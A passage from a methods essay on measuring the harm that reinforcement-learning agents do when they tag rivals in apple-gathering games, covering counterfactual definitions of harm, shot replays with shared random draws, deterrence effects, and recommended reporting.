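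The zero in the formula prevents benefits from cancelling harms. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent of patients alive, but only the second kills patients who would have lived without treatment. They make up half of the 20 per cent it kills, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient.

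Tags can likewise harm some players and benefit others. Suppose that five of ten tagged players lose ten apples each, and the other five each gain four because their patch regrows while they are away. Averaged over all ten players, the harm is five apples and the benefit is two, so the net loss is three. A study that reports "loss per hit" should state whether that is the net loss or the harm.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the harm rate, which is the share of individuals who end up worse off than under an alternative action, from the harm value, which is the expected loss. If one beam takes five apples from every target and another takes ten from half of its targets, their harm values would be equal, but the first beam's harm rate would be twice as high.

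In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a default utility instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it leaves their utility below the default and if doing it, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they calculate the amount of harm by subtracting the actual utility from the default utility or the better outcome's utility, whichever is lower.

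Suppose that a tagged player finishes with 60 apples and would have finished with 70 if the shooter had stood still. By the first definition, with standing still as the default action, the harm is ten apples. By the second, it depends on the default utility:

| Default utility (apples) | Harm from the tag (apples) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 |
| 80 | 10 |

Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who ends up worse off than waiters there can normally expect, but not a waiter in a country without tipping. Richens and colleagues object that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though half a jackpot is still a good outcome.

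Beckers and colleagues also object to default actions. If a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the obvious default action is the one the doctor took, so the prescription does not count as harm. A zap study would have the same problem if it used a policy's usual behaviour as the default, because a policy that always fires would never count as harming anyone. Richens and colleagues would avoid the problem by comparing the medicine with no treatment.

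Standing still is a sensible default to compare a zap against, because it keeps the shooter in place and removes only the beam. A default utility requires judging how many apples a player is entitled to, which isn't needed to measure damage. With standing still as the default, a player who withholds a token in Gift Refinements fails to benefit its neighbour but does not harm it, which also seems right.

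Neither definition is simple to apply when a second shooter is waiting. If player A tags a victim one step before player B would have, removing A's shot leaves the victim almost as badly off, so A seems to have done almost no harm. To find the direct harm of A's shot, Richens and colleagues would exclude its effect on B by assuming that B still doesn't fire, as in the actual game. Beckers and colleagues reach the same answer because their definition of causation allows some facts to stay fixed while the act changes.

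Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no principle for choosing which effects to exclude. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition of Beckers and colleagues allows arbitrary facts to be held fixed, which can lead to blaming the wrong person. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy sharpshooter then kills. A second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had attempted the rescue. By the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the officer harmed the soldier, although the soldier would have died either way.

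In games that require two hits for a tag, measuring the harm from each hit separately overstates the total. Removing either hit would prevent the tag, so each hit appears responsible for the whole loss. If the tag made the victim lose five apples, the losses attributed to the two hits would add up to ten. In Gathering, it is therefore better to measure the loss from each tag and divide it equally among the hits that produced the tag.

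These definitions concern what happens to the victim. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead considers how much harm an AI system expects its decision to cause, compared with a default decision. It concludes that outside observers can approximately infer this expected harm from the system's behaviour. Expected harm is closer to the psychologists' requirement that an aggressor believe the act will do harm.

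### Replaying a shot

A researcher can measure the target's loss from a shot by playing the same moment of the game twice. Just before the shot, the program saves the players' positions, the apples, all the timers and the state of the random number generator. One run then continues with the shot, and in the other, the shooter stands still instead. The loss is the target's final score without the shot minus its final score with it.

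*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) uses this method in a grid world where eight agents fight a fire together. It measures how much each agent helped its team, but the procedure would be the same for measuring harm to a rival. In one set of replays, Moghaddasi removes an agent's firefighting action and measures how much more of the map burns in the next step.

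Both runs must use the same random draws. When Moghaddasi gave them independent draws, the variance of the measured credit was 934 times larger, and 46.9 per cent of the measurements were negative, compared with none under shared draws. A negative measurement would imply that the firefighting had spread the fire.

Independent draws would be especially misleading with the formula for harm, because the formula replaces negative losses with zero but keeps positive ones. Suppose a shot has no effect, but chance makes the target's score differ between the two runs with a standard deviation of ten apples. If the differences follow a bell curve, the formula still gives an average harm of about four apples (10/√(2π)).

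Saving the random number generator's state may not keep random outcomes the same in both runs. If the game draws random numbers one after another, an extra apple in one run can use up a draw and change every random outcome after it. Assigning a random number to each square and time step in advance is safer, because each apple square then gets the same number at the same step in both runs.

A replay also has to continue long enough. Fire spreads at the next step, but a tagged player misses apples throughout its time-out, and its absence can affect regrowth long afterwards. Continuing to the end of the episode includes these effects but adds noise. For one of the trained networks that Moghaddasi tested, even 256 replays of each action to the end were too few to rank an agent's 20 possible actions reliably. Estimating the average loss over many hits should be easier if the study uses net losses,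 because errors in individual hits then tend to cancel out, which they don't in the formula with the zero.

In the run without the shot, the other players have to be able to react. A target that was in time-out has no recorded moves for those steps, so its policy must choose them. Its rivals may then go elsewhere because it is eating the apples they wanted. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) found that much of an action's effect on the outcome often comes through other agents' behaviour.

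*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate the two routes. In a simulated hospital case, a patient's treatment failed after a clinician followed an AI system's recommendation. If the clinician had overridden the recommendation at one step, the patient would have had an 82 per cent chance of successful treatment. About 46 per cent of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest from changes in the patient's condition. In an orchard game, the same analysis could distinguish between apples a victim loses because it is away and apples it loses or gains because others change their plans.

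A trained network could estimate the loss more quickly, but Moghaddasi's results suggest caution. Four networks' predictions explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the team's overall results, yet the credit they gave to individual actions was between 9 and 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. A network that accurately predicts a player's final score could be similarly wrong about how much a single zap changed it.

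*MAGIC* (2026) also compares futures that differ in one agent's action, using a learned model of the game to predict them. It scores how much the teammates' futures differ. A rescue and an attack could therefore score equally high, so a study of harm would also need to record whether the affected player ended up better or worse off.

### Switching off the beam

A simpler test is to compare whole games with and without the beam. There are two versions of it, and they answer different questions.

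In one version, trained agents keep their policies, but their shots no longer do anything. This measures the combined effect of all hits on agents that have already learned to play with the beam. They still spend time aiming and stay away from dangerous players, so the losses from those habits remain in both games.

In the other version, agents train without the beam from the start. When Perolat and colleagues did this in the commons game, the agents frequently exhausted the apples. Agents trained this way may learn different routes, crowd into different places and eat at a different rate. The comparison therefore shows how having the beam affects a group over the whole of training, but not how much each zap contributed.

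Replays that remove a single shot can give a different answer from either version. In the commons game, removing one tag would probably make little difference to the orchard, because the other tags would still limit the number of harvesters. Removing all the tags could let the agents strip the orchard. Adding up the effects of single shots could therefore miss much of the tags' combined benefit.

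### One tag in three orchards

The following numbers are invented. Twelve players share an orchard, and one tags another for 25 steps. The table gives the change in each player's final score caused by the tag, measured against a replay in which the shooter stands still.

| State of the orchard | Victim | Shooter | Ten other players together | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
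| Thin | −1 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| Stripped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the full orchard, the victim loses one apple for every five steps it is absent. The other players gain nothing from its absence, because they already have as many apples as they can pick. In the stripped orchard, the victim loses nothing, because there are no apples to pick.

In the thin orchard, the victim would have picked two apples during the time-out. These apples stay on the board instead, and three more grow nearby. The players later eat all five, with one going to the victim, one to the shooter and three to the others. The victim ends up one apple worse off, even though the group gains three.

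The harm an agent does depends on when its hits land as well as how many land. Suppose that the orchard is full for the first half of an episode and stripped for the second, so a victim loses five apples per hit in the first half and none in the second. Agents A and B each fire 40 times with a hit rate of 25 per cent, so each lands ten hits. A lands eight of them in the first half and B lands two. A's victims lose 8 × 5 = 40 apples and B's lose 2 × 5 = 10. A therefore does four times as much harm as B under the same rules, with the same number of zaps and the same hit rate.

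Agents that have learned to fire when apples are scarce would tend to resemble B.

### What the three factors leave out

The identity covers the harm done by landed zaps but not by overpicking. Researchers can also use a replay to measure the harm from overpicking. In the replay, the player stands still instead of stepping onto the last apple in a patch, and the researchers compare the other players' scores with those in the original game. They could then add up both kinds of harm in apples.

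Harm from deterrence is harder to measure. Suppose a guard lands two hits in an episode, and each makes its target lose five apples. The identity gives a harm of ten apples. But three neighbours have learned to stay out of the guarded area, where each would have picked 20 more apples than it found elsewhere. The identity omits their combined loss of 60 apples because none of them was hit.

Measuring this loss would require retraining the neighbours with an unarmed player in the guard's place. Replaying the two shots would not reveal it, and neither would disabling the beam after training, because the neighbours would still keep away. Even with retraining, their scores might not rise by the full 60 apples, because without a guard they might strip the area.

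Zap counts also depend on how often a player has the chance to zap. A player that never meets another can't tag anyone. For example, an agent that fires on 80 per cent of the steps when a rival is within range will fire eight times if there are ten such steps. An agent that fires on only 10 per cent of them will fire 20 times if there are 200. The second agent has the higher count because it is in a busier part of the map.

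Dividing the number of zaps by the number of chances to zap corrects for unequal chances, but it can also conceal hunting. An agent that follows its rival creates most of its own chances, and its rate per chance may be ordinary. A study should therefore report the number of chances as well as the rate. To estimate how much of the difference in chances comes from the map, researchers could start both agents from the same set of positions and count how often each comes within range of a rival.

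### When a count is enough

A zap count works best for comparing policies under the same rules, on the same map and against the same opponents, but even then the difference has to be large. If the hit rate and the loss per hit could each differ by up to a factor of two, one policy must fire more than four times as often as another before we can tell from the count alone which did more harm. Even a limit of two can be too low. In the largest evolved world, blind agents attacked 4.3 times as often as sighted ones, just enough to pass this test, but their hit rate was only a third as high.

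Counts are also good for spotting changes during training. A sudden rise in zaps, or a long stretch with none, is a reason to watch recordings from that period. In the commons game, a researcher could notice the start of the conflict from the number of tags, but would need the harvest data to discover that the conflict helped the group.

Counts from different games should not be ranked together. A player who is hit loses 50 points in one game, five steps in another and a life in a third, and there is no general way to convert between these losses.

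A study that uses zaps as evidence of harm should report at least the following:

- all zaps and landed zaps for each player
- the number of steps each player was in play, and the number with another player within range
- what a hit does to the score and playing time of both players
- each player's score with the beam working and with it disabled, and whether the agents trained again in between
- the average loss per landed zap in a random sample of replays, with the default action used.

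The first three items come from the log and the rules. The last two need extra games, but not many. If losses from individual hits have a standard deviation of four apples, 100 sampled hits are enough to estimate the average loss to within about 0.8 apples with 95 per cent confidence. With shared random draws, each hit needs only one extra run, because the original game is the other run in the comparison.
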